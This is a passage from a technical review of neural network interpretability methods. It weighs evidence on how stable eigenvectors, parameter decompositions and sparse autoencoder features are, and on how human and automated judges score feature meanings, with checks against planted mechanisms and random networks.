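Pearce and colleagues trained models of several sizes, five times at each size, and compared eigenvectors of the same rank (top with top, second with second, and so on). Averaged over the ten digits, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, generally higher in larger models. Similarity falls for lower-ranked eigenvectors, but they show this only in a plot, without exact values. They also compared models of different sizes and found that the top eigenvectors were mostly similar when the sizes were close.

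Comparing by rank is strict because it doesn't search for the best match, so having many candidates doesn't inflate the scores. It also penalises two models that have the same eigenvectors in a different order, which may account for some of the decline at lower ranks.

But Pearce and colleagues give no random baseline, and the images could produce part of the similarity. All five models saw the same handwritten 3s, and the top eigenvector for a digit often resembles a stroke or a typical example of that digit. Comparing the top eigenvector for 3 in one run with those for other digits in another run would be an easy check. A similarity of 0.85 for the matched pairs would be much less impressive if these mismatched pairs scored 0.6 than if they scored 0.1.

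The result rules out one worry, that the top eigenvectors are accidents of a particular initialization. The evidence is weaker for lower-ranked eigenvectors, which matter for some explanations, such as the one for the badly drawn 5.

### Unique eigenvectors that turn easily

Should we conclude that lower-ranked eigenvectors are less real? Not necessarily, because unique eigenvectors can differ a great deal between two networks that compute almost the same function. Take

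Q = diag(1, 1.01)

The matrix has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are unique up to sign. Suppose a second training run gives the same matrix except that both off-diagonal entries are 0.01 instead of 0. The output changes by 0.02x₁x₂. For the input (3, 1), it goes from 10.01 to 10.07, and for any input of length one it changes by at most 0.01. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is above 0.9999.

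The eigenvectors, however, turn by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (1.01 − 1) = 2

so θ is about 32 degrees. The top eigenvector moves from (0, 1) to about (0.53, 0.85), and the cosine between the old and the new one is 0.85. This happens to be in the middle of the range that Pearce and colleagues report for top eigenvectors.

In general, tan 2θ is twice the off-diagonal change divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.5, the same change would turn the eigenvectors by only about one degree. We should therefore expect eigenvectors with well-separated eigenvalues to recur and those with eigenvalues close together to vary, even when the two networks agree closely on every input. Eigenvalues are usually closer together at lower ranks, so this could explain much of the decline there. Plotting similarity against the eigenvalue gap instead of rank would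 help test this explanation. Tensor similarity, the comparison of whole functions described in the previous section, would also help, because it shows whether the two networks compute nearly the same thing.

When the eigenvalues are close, it is fairer to compare subspaces. If v₁, …, v_k and v′₁, …, v′_k are perpendicular directions of length one, the overlap of the two subspaces is

(1/k) Σ_ij (v_i·v′_j)²

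The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, and it doesn't depend on which directions one chooses within each subspace. In the example the overlap is 1, but only because the function has two inputs, so the only plane in its input space is the whole space. In 784 dimensions, an overlap of 1 between two planes would be strong evidence, since random planes overlap by 2/784, or about 0.3%, on average.

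Subspace comparisons need a chance baseline too, because two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d. With k = 400 and d = 784, that is 51%. The subspace should also end at a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues, because ending it between two nearly equal ones makes it as unstable as the individual eigenvectors.

A subspace that recurs in two networks is evidence that both respond to those directions as a group, but it doesn't determine how to divide the subspace into components, so a claim that one particular direction is a feature needs other support.

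### Decomposing one language model more than once

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stability of VPD, their parameter decomposition method, by running it with different random seeds and computing the mean max cosine similarity between the results. They did the same for transcoders. The table also gives their baselines from VPD components at the start of training.

| Components compared | Similarity across seeds | Baseline |
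|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one parts | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD parts grouped into larger units | 0.32 | |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on layer outputs | 0.61 | |
| Transcoders trained on the final prediction | 0.44 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final prediction | 0.35 | |

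These figures concern decomposition stability, since the description of the test mentions new seeds for the decomposition but not new language models. The row for larger units is less clear because Bushnaq and colleagues label it "cross-model" without explanation. They use the term elsewhere in the paper for comparisons between decompositions of different sizes, so it probably doesn't refer to two independently trained language models. None of the rows can safely count as evidence that features recur across such models.

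The figure for whole rank-one parts is the most relevant for VPD because it covers the read and write directions together. The similarity of two parts is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions, so a score of 0.28 would result if both directions were off by about 58 degrees. That score is 23 times the baseline, so the decompositions clearly have something in common, but a typical part of one has no close match in the other.

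The same average could arise if every part had a mediocre match, or if about 27% of the parts had a perfect match and the rest had none beyond chance. In the second case, an analyst could trust the parts that recur and set the others aside, so the distribution would be more useful than the mean. Match quality may indeed vary between parts. The similarities for read and write directions multiply to 0.25, which is less than 0.28, and this suggests that parts with a well-matched read direction also tend to have a well-matched write direction.

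The stability of transcoders depends on the training objective. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output have a stability of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for those trained on the final prediction. Reproducing an entire layer output constrains a transcoder much more than reproducing a prediction does, which leaves fewer ways for transcoders to differ. But Bushnaq and colleagues regard some of each layer's output as noise that doesn't affect the prediction. If they are right, part of the higher stability comes from copying that noise.

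The published baselines cover only VPD, so it is unclear how much of the transcoder scores is due to chance. A larger dictionary gives each component more candidates to match, which by itself raises the score.

### A stable count of parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders often show feature splitting when given extra capacity, meaning that several narrow components replace one broad one. In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of parts in their main decomposition, and counted the parts that were active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. For transcoders, it grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

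This is good evidence that VPD doesn't use extra capacity to split its components. The adversarial masks prevent this by ruling out narrow copies of one mechanism, for the same reason they rule out the lookup table described earlier. The decompositions also stayed about as sparse and accurate, so the constant component count didn't come with worse performance.

However, two decompositions could each use 7,000 parts and have none in common, so a constant count doesn't imply constant parts. To test for splitting directly, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of components in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a large one. They counted two components as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57.0% for transcoders when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 units, and 2.7% for VPD between the smallest and largest runs.

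The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. VPD write directions have an average best match of only 0.48 across seeds, which is below the threshold, so many parts probably have no match in the other decomposition and therefore can't have two. Distinguishing a lack of splitting from a lack of agreement would require the number of parts with exactly one match.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

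The most detailed evidence on stability comes from sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of them on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. Each component has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a component as shared if both directions matched the same component in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 components were shared. For a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were shared.

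About 35% of the components in any one of the nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer had no match in the other eight. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima. Song, Muhamed and colleagues drew a different lesson the same year in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025).

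In a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each component reappears in another run, instead of comparing pairs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 components. They called a component stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of the components were stable and 10% unstable, and the average component reappeared in about 75% of runs.

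This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, though it seems much better. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model with a smaller dictionary and required a match only between decoder directions. Their more useful finding is that the average similarity combines two groups, features that nearly always recur and features that hardly ever do. More training doesn't eliminate the second group, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

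The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference. The table shows results for three types at similar levels of sparsity. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Type | Average active components | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each component) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
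| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the largest) | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

An analyst who chose a method for its stability alone would pick the least accurate type here. Greater stability doesn't always come with lower accuracy, though. At an explained variance of 0.902, 3.8% of JumpReLU's components were unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the stable components also matter more. They removed random sets of stable components and, separately, sets of unstable components four times as large to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. The effect on reconstruction partly follows from the training objective, which rewards every run for finding the directions that reduce its error most. The effect on predictions is more informative, because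 the autoencoders were never trained to preserve them. Stability also collapsed when the autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a kind of control that a later section examines.

### Stable subspaces with unstable components

Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that many unstable components are different descriptions of the same region. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable components in one run and measured how well these captured the unstable components in another. The directions fit the second run's components almost as well as those of the first.

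The unstable components have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, so we should expect the full subspaces to overlap substantially by chance. The comparison is more convincing for the first few directions, where chance overlap is small. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable component arises this way.

They also built an artificial dataset to test whether shared subspaces could cause instability. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Components for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the learned directions together still indicated the shared plane. These 20 features were real, since the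 researchers had put them in the data, but their components were unstable because the autoencoder could not single them out.

Bilinear autoencoders, whose components are quadratic functions of the activations, show the same pattern. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained them on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. They varied the strength of the sparsity penalty and compared three forms of component: a single squared direction, a combination of a few squared directions, and an unrestricted quadratic function.

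To compare two autoencoders as wholes, Dooms and colleagues summarised each one in a matrix, K or K′, and computed

sim(K, K′) = 2 tr(KᵀK′) / (‖K‖² + ‖K′‖²)

which equals 1 only if the matrices are identical. They compared individual components by one-to-one matching. Autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty agreed on 15% to 50% at the level of individual components, but on more than 90% as wholes when their sparsity was similar. Between the three forms, individual agreement was lower still, while overall agreement remained high. Different constraints thus recovered much the same input subspace and divided it up differently.

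Chance can't easily explain this agreement. The activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the space of quadratic functions on them has 524,800, and 8,192 components can span at most 1.6% of it. Shared data is a more serious alternative explanation. All the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the same activations, and any method that minimises reconstruction error has to capture the directions in which the activations vary most. Principal component analysis finds exactly those directions, so comparing its subspace with the shared one would show how much of the agreement shared data leaves unexplained.

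Dooms and colleagues suggest that if different decompositions recover the same structure, which one is interpretable matters more than which one is true. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe the activations, but it doesn't help establish that the network computes with a particular component, because at most a few of the competing dictionaries can be correct about that.

### Matches without a shared mechanism

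The example neuron shows how recurrence can mislead. Suppose two independently trained networks each contain one product neuron that computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂). The eigendecomposition returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both, although neither network squares x₁ or x₂. Any unique decomposition of a function gives the same result for every network that computes that function, so recurring eigenvectors are evidence that training reliably finds the same function, but they don't show which of several descriptions of it fits the mechanism.

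The usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, can also hide the difference because it accepts directions up to 45.6 degrees apart. The direction x₁ from the squares and the direction x₁ + x₂ from the product are 45 degrees apart, so they would count as the same component.

Shared method choices can also create matches. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learnt from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that these autoencoders had all started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. Runs that share a seed aren't independent, even if they are trained on different activations.

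For trained networks, the corresponding precaution is to vary the data as well as the seed. If an eigenvector recurs in two networks trained on digits handwritten by different people, the peculiarities of one dataset can't explain the recurrence, though the general shape of a 3 still could.

### Features without a match

Conversely, a component without a match in another network can still be a feature. Suppose one network computes x₁² − x₂² with a product neuron and another computes it with two squared neurons. Reading the neurons directly from the weights gives different directions in the two networks, and both readings are correct.

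Bushnaq and colleagues point out that neural networks may learn so well because many different settings of the weights solve the same problem. They think even a single network may have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct answer, so they hesitate to put much weight on agreement between seeds. This would explain some of VPD's low scores, but it is hard to distinguish from the possibility that the method often stops at a poor solution. If the decompositions are equally faithful, they should do equally well under the same interventions. One could test this by running the same adversarial search on two mismatched decompositions.

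A feature can also be real but specific to one network. In the backdoored house-number classifier, a component that detects the black diamond would have no match in a classifier trained on clean images, so an analyst who kept only recurring components would discard it.

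## Evidence from human and automated judgements of meaning

An analyst can remove components, predict outputs from them and match them across networks without knowing what any of them means. But to explain the network, the analyst has to say what the components mean, and someone has to judge whether those interpretations are right.

When a network's inputs are images, the judge can look at a picture of the component, because the embedding weights translate an eigenvector into a pattern of pixels. For a language model, the judge usually reads passages that activate the component, with the activating tokens highlighted. The judge can also use a written label, such as "coordinating conjunctions", to predict which new passages will activate the component. Making a picture requires only the weights, but looking at it tests only whether the pattern is recognizable. A label is more useful as evidence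 because new inputs can prove it wrong.

### Conditions for a fair test

People easily see meaning in random patterns, so a fair test should include controls, such as random directions, to measure how often judges pass meaningless items. The judges should not know which network or method a component came from. The analyst should pick components at random or by a rule fixed in advance, since almost any decomposition with thousands of components will contain a few that look impressive.

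The examples should also cover the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, recall that early work found sparse autoencoder components very interpretable, especially at their highest activations. Weak activations later proved harder to interpret, so a label written from the strongest examples may fit only a small part of what a component responds to.

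At least two judges should rate the same components, and their agreement should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of components at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

### Strokes, edges and digits

Work on bilinear models relies mostly on visual inspection. Pearce and colleagues projected the top eigenvectors of their digit classifiers into pixel space and inspected the images. The top positive eigenvector for each digit shows either a typical stroke or something like a standard example of the whole digit. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors pick out the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors, which count against a 5, are harder to interpret, but they generally seem to respond to signs of another digit, such as an upward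 curve at the top right.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors look like edge detectors. One for trousers is concentrated on the gap between the legs. An image that is bright on only one side of the edge produces a large response, because its overlaps with the eigenvector's positive and negative regions don't cancel.

Dooms and colleagues found similar patterns in their three-layer χ-net for house numbers. Some of the most important input directions resembled rough digits and others edge detectors. They also traced the top eigenvector for each digit from the last bilinear layer back to the pixels, which gave recognisable digits. This tracing treats the earlier layers as exactly linear, when in this model they are only nearly so, and the resulting pictures therefore omit the contribution of the nonlinear terms in those layers.

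These findings are mainly qualitative, and Pearce and colleagues describe theirs that way. People can see a 5 in a pattern much more easily if they already know that it belongs to the output for 5. Researchers could easily run a blinded test by showing people the patterns without the class and asking them to name the digit, with a 10% chance of guessing correctly. The average image of each digit would be a useful control, because people would recognise it easily even though it contains no information about the network.

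These pictures are better evidence than usual in one respect. They show the top eigenvector for every class, so the researcher can't pick favourites. By contrast, Dooms and colleagues' later paper on bilinear autoencoders opens with a figure of three components that they describe as hand-picked, and gives random examples in an appendix. Hand-picked examples show what a component can look like, but not what a typical one looks like.

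Even a fixed rule can draw attention to the wrong component. Dooms and colleagues examined a house-number 3 that looked almost like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a pattern for 9, but many smaller negative contributions kept the score for 9 low. Negative eigenvectors were similarly decisive for the badly drawn 5.

### How training noise changes the pictures

Pearce and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on images with different amounts of random noise. An average digit has a norm of about 0.3, and noise with a norm of 1 leaves it heavily distorted but still readable. As the noise increased, patterns that looked more like digits replaced the scattered edge pixels mentioned earlier.

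Training with noise changes the network, not how well the eigendecomposition works, since it is exact for all the models. Suppose two digits differ by 0.1 in one pixel at the edge and by 0.1 in each of 100 pixels in the middle. Without noise, the edge pixel alone separates them perfectly. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every pixel, the difference at the edge is no larger than the noise, but the average of the 100 middle pixels still differs by 0.1 and its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Training with noise therefore rewards broad patterns, which people also find easier to recognise.

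The scattered eigenvectors described the network trained without noise just as accurately, and arguably more usefully, because they showed its overfitting. The masks described earlier also worked without looking like digits. Dooms and colleagues also trained their χ-net with noise, which may partly explain its tidy patterns.

### Intruder detection

Text components have no pictures to inspect, so researchers need another way to measure whether the examples that activate a component belong together. In intruder detection, a judge tries to pick out the one example that does not activate the component. Paulo and Belrose used this test on sparse autoencoders for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters.

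1. Take one component and divide its activations into ten groups (deciles) by strength.
2. Pick a decile at random and draw four passages from it, each 32 tokens long.
3. Draw a fifth passage, the intruder, which activates some other component but not this one.
4. Highlight the activating tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
5. Ask the judge which of the five passages is the intruder.
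6. Repeat with new passages, and score the component by the share of correct answers.

Guessing gives a score of 20%. Nobody has to write a label, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

Human judges averaged 65% on 56 components, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the components scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The judges were the researchers, though they didn't see which decile the passages came from. The scores for single components are rough because some rest on only eight trials, and with that few, a component whose true score is 65% will often score between about 48% and 82%.

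In a variation, all five passages activate the component, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a component had one meaning and was either on or off, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. The judge, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong one among weak ones only around 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these components can't be both on-off and limited to one meaning.

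High scores can have a simple cause, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge, a language model, had to find the intruder among stretches of proteins' amino acid chains, and was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 components that passed the language model's test also passed with the rule. The components may well respond to particular amino acids, so the passes aren't necessarily false, but they are no evidence that a component represents anything subtler. Researchers could run the same control on text by giving a judge the highlighted tokens without their context.

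Intruder detection also can't show whether a component covers its whole category. If the four passages all highlight years, the judge will easily spot the odd one out, even when the component responds only to years in football reports. Drawing the intruder from passages that mention years in other contexts would reveal this.

Analysts also need to separate inputs by sign when judging eigenvectors of bilinear layers. Inputs that overlap strongly with an eigenvector activate it whether the overlap is positive or negative, and the two groups may have nothing in common. A judge who saw a mixture could fail a component that would make sense with the signs separated.

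### Scores for parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, with a language model as the judge, to compare transcoders with VPD, their parameter decomposition method. They chose VPD's examples by causal importance, a prediction of how much a component is needed at a given position, and matched the intruders to the examples by how densely the passages activate components.

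Discarding importance values below 0.1 greatly raised VPD's scores. With this cut-off, its components scored about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the language model's final prediction.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cut-off by its small effect on behaviour. The language model's loss is 2.94 with every component whose importance is above 0, and 2.95 with only those above 0.1. This is a good reason to ignore the small values. The transcoders also had a kind of cut-off, since they kept only their largest activations. But the better coherence scores describe only the stronger uses of each component. The average of 205 components per position counts everything above 0, so it would be wrong to say that a typical prediction needs 205 components with that level of coherence.

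The network that assigns the importance values can use the whole text, including text after the current position. It might therefore select a coherent set of passages for a component whose own read direction responds to unrelated inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also measure activity more locally, as the overlap of the read direction with the layer's input, scaled by the length of the write direction. They find that components tend to be active on coherent categories by this measure too. Running the intruder test on local activity would show how much of the score is due to the components themselves.

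Local activity can be positive or negative, just as an eigenvector's overlap can. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints that, in some decompositions, a component contributed to two unrelated computations, one when the overlap was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

### Automated labels

VPD returns far too many components for people to label by hand, so Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the 10,000 most frequently active ones. For each component, they gave it

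- up to 30 randomly chosen passages in which the importance exceeded 0.1, with up to 20 tokens of context on either side;
- tables of the tokens most associated with the component, both as inputs and as predictions;
- the component's place in the network and how often it is active;
- instructions on how to read the numbers, including a warning that positive and negative activity may reflect different roles.

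Gemini then wrote an eight-word label and a short summary of its reasoning. Choosing passages at random is better than choosing the strongest ones, but the procedure has no step for checking the label on new text.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a pattern that the labels seem to have missed. Two query components in layer 1, numbers 149 and 497, tend to be active on the tokens right after the first token of a text, so they respond to position rather than to a kind of word. The evidence given to Gemini doesn't seem to state the position directly, so to identify the pattern Gemini would have had to notice that almost no text came before those tokens.

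Labels can also be correct but too vague to tell components apart. The web version of the paper lists value components that tend to be active together with one punctuation component, with labels including "fires on punctuation and symbols", "structural punctuation and syntax symbols" and "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens". A reader could hardly match these labels to the right components. Another label is "fires on periods and member access operators". A member access operator is the dot in code such as "page.title", so this component may simply respond to the character ".".

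In a harder test, a judge would match labels with passages from several components with similar labels. If the judge can't do this, either the labels are too vague or the components do nearly the same thing.

### From labels to predictions

If a label captures everything a component responds to, a judge who knows the label should be able to predict the component's activity on any text. If the judge's predictions then replace the true activations, the language model should work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt to do this for sparse autoencoders had mostly negative results.

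One reason a label can do well in a test and still fail on ordinary text may be that active tokens are much rarer there. Suppose a component is active on one token in 1,000, and a judge using its label recognises 95% of the active tokens and wrongly accepts 1% of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the judge is right 97% of the time. But a million tokens of ordinary text contain 1,000 active tokens and 999,000 inactive ones. The judge accepts 950 of the active tokens and 9,990 of the inactive ones, so more than nine in ten of the predicted activations are wrong. Studies that score labels should therefore report false alarms at the component's natural frequency, or at least use inactive examples that are hard to reject.

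### Language models as judges

Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only to the extent that they agree with people. They compared intruder scores from several now fairly old models with human scores for the same 56 components.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
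| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

On a smaller set of 40 components, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs, so it agreed with one judge almost as well as the judges agreed with each other. The judges mostly gave higher scores than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

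Some of the models' scores correlated more strongly with each other than with human scores. The correlation between Claude and QwQ, for instance, was 0.91. The models may share biases that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier because they were based on fewer trials, and noise alone would lower their correlations with the models' scores.

*C²R* (2026) found broadly similar results when three people repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting when components of a sparse autoencoder would be active. The model gave the same answer as the people 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. That match rate still leaves about 12 disagreements in each person's 450 predictions, and if most components have similar scores, a few disagreements are enough to change their order. We can therefore trust such a judge more for the average quality of a method than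 for ranking its components.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people and an automated system rated the same 40 sparse autoencoder features. The two people agreed with each other on whether a feature passed in 92.5% of cases, and the system agreed with one of them in 95.0% and with the other in 92.5%. When the people had to assign a more specific label for a relation, their agreement fell to 70%. Some pass decisions also depend on which model is the judge. On 250 features, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for one score and 80.4% for another.

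None of these human comparisons concerned components taken from weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) comes closer, because a language model judged lists of the five tokens that each feature's weights most favour. The model's verdicts agreed well with an automatic classifier's, but this doesn't show whether people would agree with either.

Agreement with people is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a language model can stand in for a human judge. If people see meaning where the network computes nothing useful, a model that reproduces their judgements will repeat their mistake. This is a practical concern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automated scores often fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

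### Should components have to make sense to people?

Dooms and colleagues would give human judgement little weight. In their χ-net paper they argue that interpretability research should look for "mechanisms important to the model, not humans". They object that interpretability has no clear definition, so researchers can pick attractive examples and draw incomplete conclusions. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, not for using concepts that people have words for, so selecting components that are easy to read could hide much of the computation. The digit classifier that relied on pixels near the edge is an example. Even so, Dooms and colleagues present their own recognisable digits as evidence that the χ-net is interpretable.

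A component that nobody can describe is of little use for explanation or audit. An engineer could still measure or remove it, but an auditor checking whether a model treats two groups of applicants differently needs to know what the component responds to so they can choose which new situations to test.

Paulo and Belrose, however, count a component as interpretable if people can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from others, even if they can't put the meaning into words. This looser requirement is sensible, since people can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it. An auditor would still need a description to write a rule or a report.

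But a component can be easy to understand without being a unit of the network. In the example neuron, x₁² − x₂², let x₁ be the amount of ink in the top half of an image and x₂ the amount in the bottom half. The eigenvectors stand for "ink at the top" and "ink at the bottom", and the factors of the product stand for "more ink at the top than at the bottom" and "total ink". A judge would easily understand all four descriptions and have no reason to prefer one pair, although the neuron as built computes only the difference and the total.

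## Checks against planted mechanisms and untrained networks

A test of components can wrongly reject a component that the network uses or accept one that it doesn't. To measure how often this happens, researchers need networks for which they already know the right answer. They plant a mechanism in some of these networks and train others on a task that seems to allow only one mechanism. They also use networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing, so a test for learnt features should reject all their components.

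### A hidden rule in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues took their known answer from a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Entrants received a network that sorted handwritten digits into "true" and "false", and had to work out the labelling rule. The rule labels an image "true" if it has a high cosine similarity to one target picture of a 1 or to the target's complement, which is the same picture with light and dark swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had already solved the challenge, but they needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

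The challenge network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same rule and eigendecomposed the interaction matrix for the "true" output minus the "false" output. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were at or near zero. The main eigenvector is positive where the target is bright and negative where it is dark.

A made-up four-pixel example shows why one eigenvector is enough to detect both a target image and its complement. Let the target be (1, 1, 0, 0), the complement (0, 0, 1, 1), and the eigenvector v = (½, ½, −½, −½). Then v·x is 1 for the target and −1 for the complement, so both squares are 1. The image (1, 0, 1, 0) matches half of each and gives 0.

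A square is never negative, so the network also needs a threshold below which it answers "false". Biases can supply one, because

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

and the last term is a constant. Without biases, the network has to make its threshold out of the image. In the four-pixel case it could subtract ¼‖x‖², which is ½ for all three images above, but this would add three eigenvectors with eigenvalue −¼ that have nothing to do with the target. Pearce and colleagues found that networks without biases did rely on quadratic quantities that happened to stay constant in the training data, and that these generalised badly. Adding biases helped greatly in this task, although they report that training often fails to make use of them.

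Two smaller eigenvectors remained even with biases. They sharpened the decision boundary around the training images, and one seemed to treat diagonal strokes as evidence against "true". Stronger regularisation removed them. The planted rule specifies only what the network should compute, so how the network computes it depends on training. This network learnt these two eigenvectors even though they are not part of the rule, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as errors of the decomposition.

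The result is encouraging, though Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvector with the target by eye and already knew the answer. The rule also suits the eigendecomposition unusually well. When an interaction matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the output is λ(v·x)², which is both a square and a product of two equal factors. Both forms therefore give the same direction, v, whereas they give different directions for the example neuron, x₁² − x₂².

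A harder test would use two hand-built bilinear layers that compute x₁² − x₂², one with a single product neuron and the other with two squared neurons. Their eigenvectors are identical, so any test that depends only on the function will give the same answer for both layers and be wrong about one of them.

### Toy models for parameter decomposition

Researchers tested parameter decomposition on small networks before language models. The early version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, called APD, used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered on an input, then kept the k most important parts and trained them to reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) replaced this procedure with random removals, to which VPD later added an adversary.

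The simplest toy network squeezes its inputs through too few dimensions and then tries to restore them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five inputs and only two hidden dimensions, the network has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each column of W belongs to one input and matters only when that input is active, so the expected parts are the five columns.

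*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* measured recovery by the mean cosine similarity between each true column and its closest part, and by the ratio of their lengths. SPD's mean similarity was 1.000 both for this network and for one with 40 inputs in ten dimensions. The lengths of SPD's parts were within about 1% of the true ones, whereas APD's parts were about 10% too short.

In two dimensions, a high similarity score is almost no evidence that SPD recovered the planted mechanisms. SPD had 20 parts available, and the closest of 20 random directions in a plane has an average cosine of about 0.98 with any given column. The fact that only five of the 20 parts ended up with an appreciable size is much stronger evidence. In ten dimensions, random directions match far less well, so a score of 1.000 is better evidence than it is in two.

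The table summarises the other toy networks. The last three must output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for every input x_i, with half as many neurons as inputs. The matrix W_in feeds the neurons, and W_out carries their results to the output.

| Toy network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition with an identity matrix in the middle | One part per input, and a block for the identity | Failed |
| 100 inputs, 50 neurons in one layer | One part per input in W_in, one block in W_out | One part per input in both |
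| The same task over two layers | Similar to one layer, but neurons contribute slightly too much | Could decompose it, with more errors |
| 102 inputs, 51 neurons over three layers | Similar to one layer | Struggled |

SPD's results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed. APD recovered the right parts only for a narrow range of settings and was especially sensitive to k. A researcher can choose k well in a toy network because the number of active mechanisms is known, but that number is usually unknown in a language model.

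The correct decomposition of W_out wasn't known. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* claimed one mechanism per input, while *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* claims a single block of rank 50. The later paper gives reasons to prefer the block, including that SPD reproduces the network's computation more cleanly and fits unpublished theory better. These arguments are reasonable, but clean reproduction is one of the criteria that planted mechanisms were meant to test independently.

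The answer also depended on how heavily the researchers penalised importance. When the penalty was too large, SPD split the W_out block into roughly one part per input, much as APD had. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical bug, apparently a function that allowed negative importance values. The toy network was useful here because the researchers knew what answer to expect, so the splitting looked suspicious.

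### Does the toy contain superposition?

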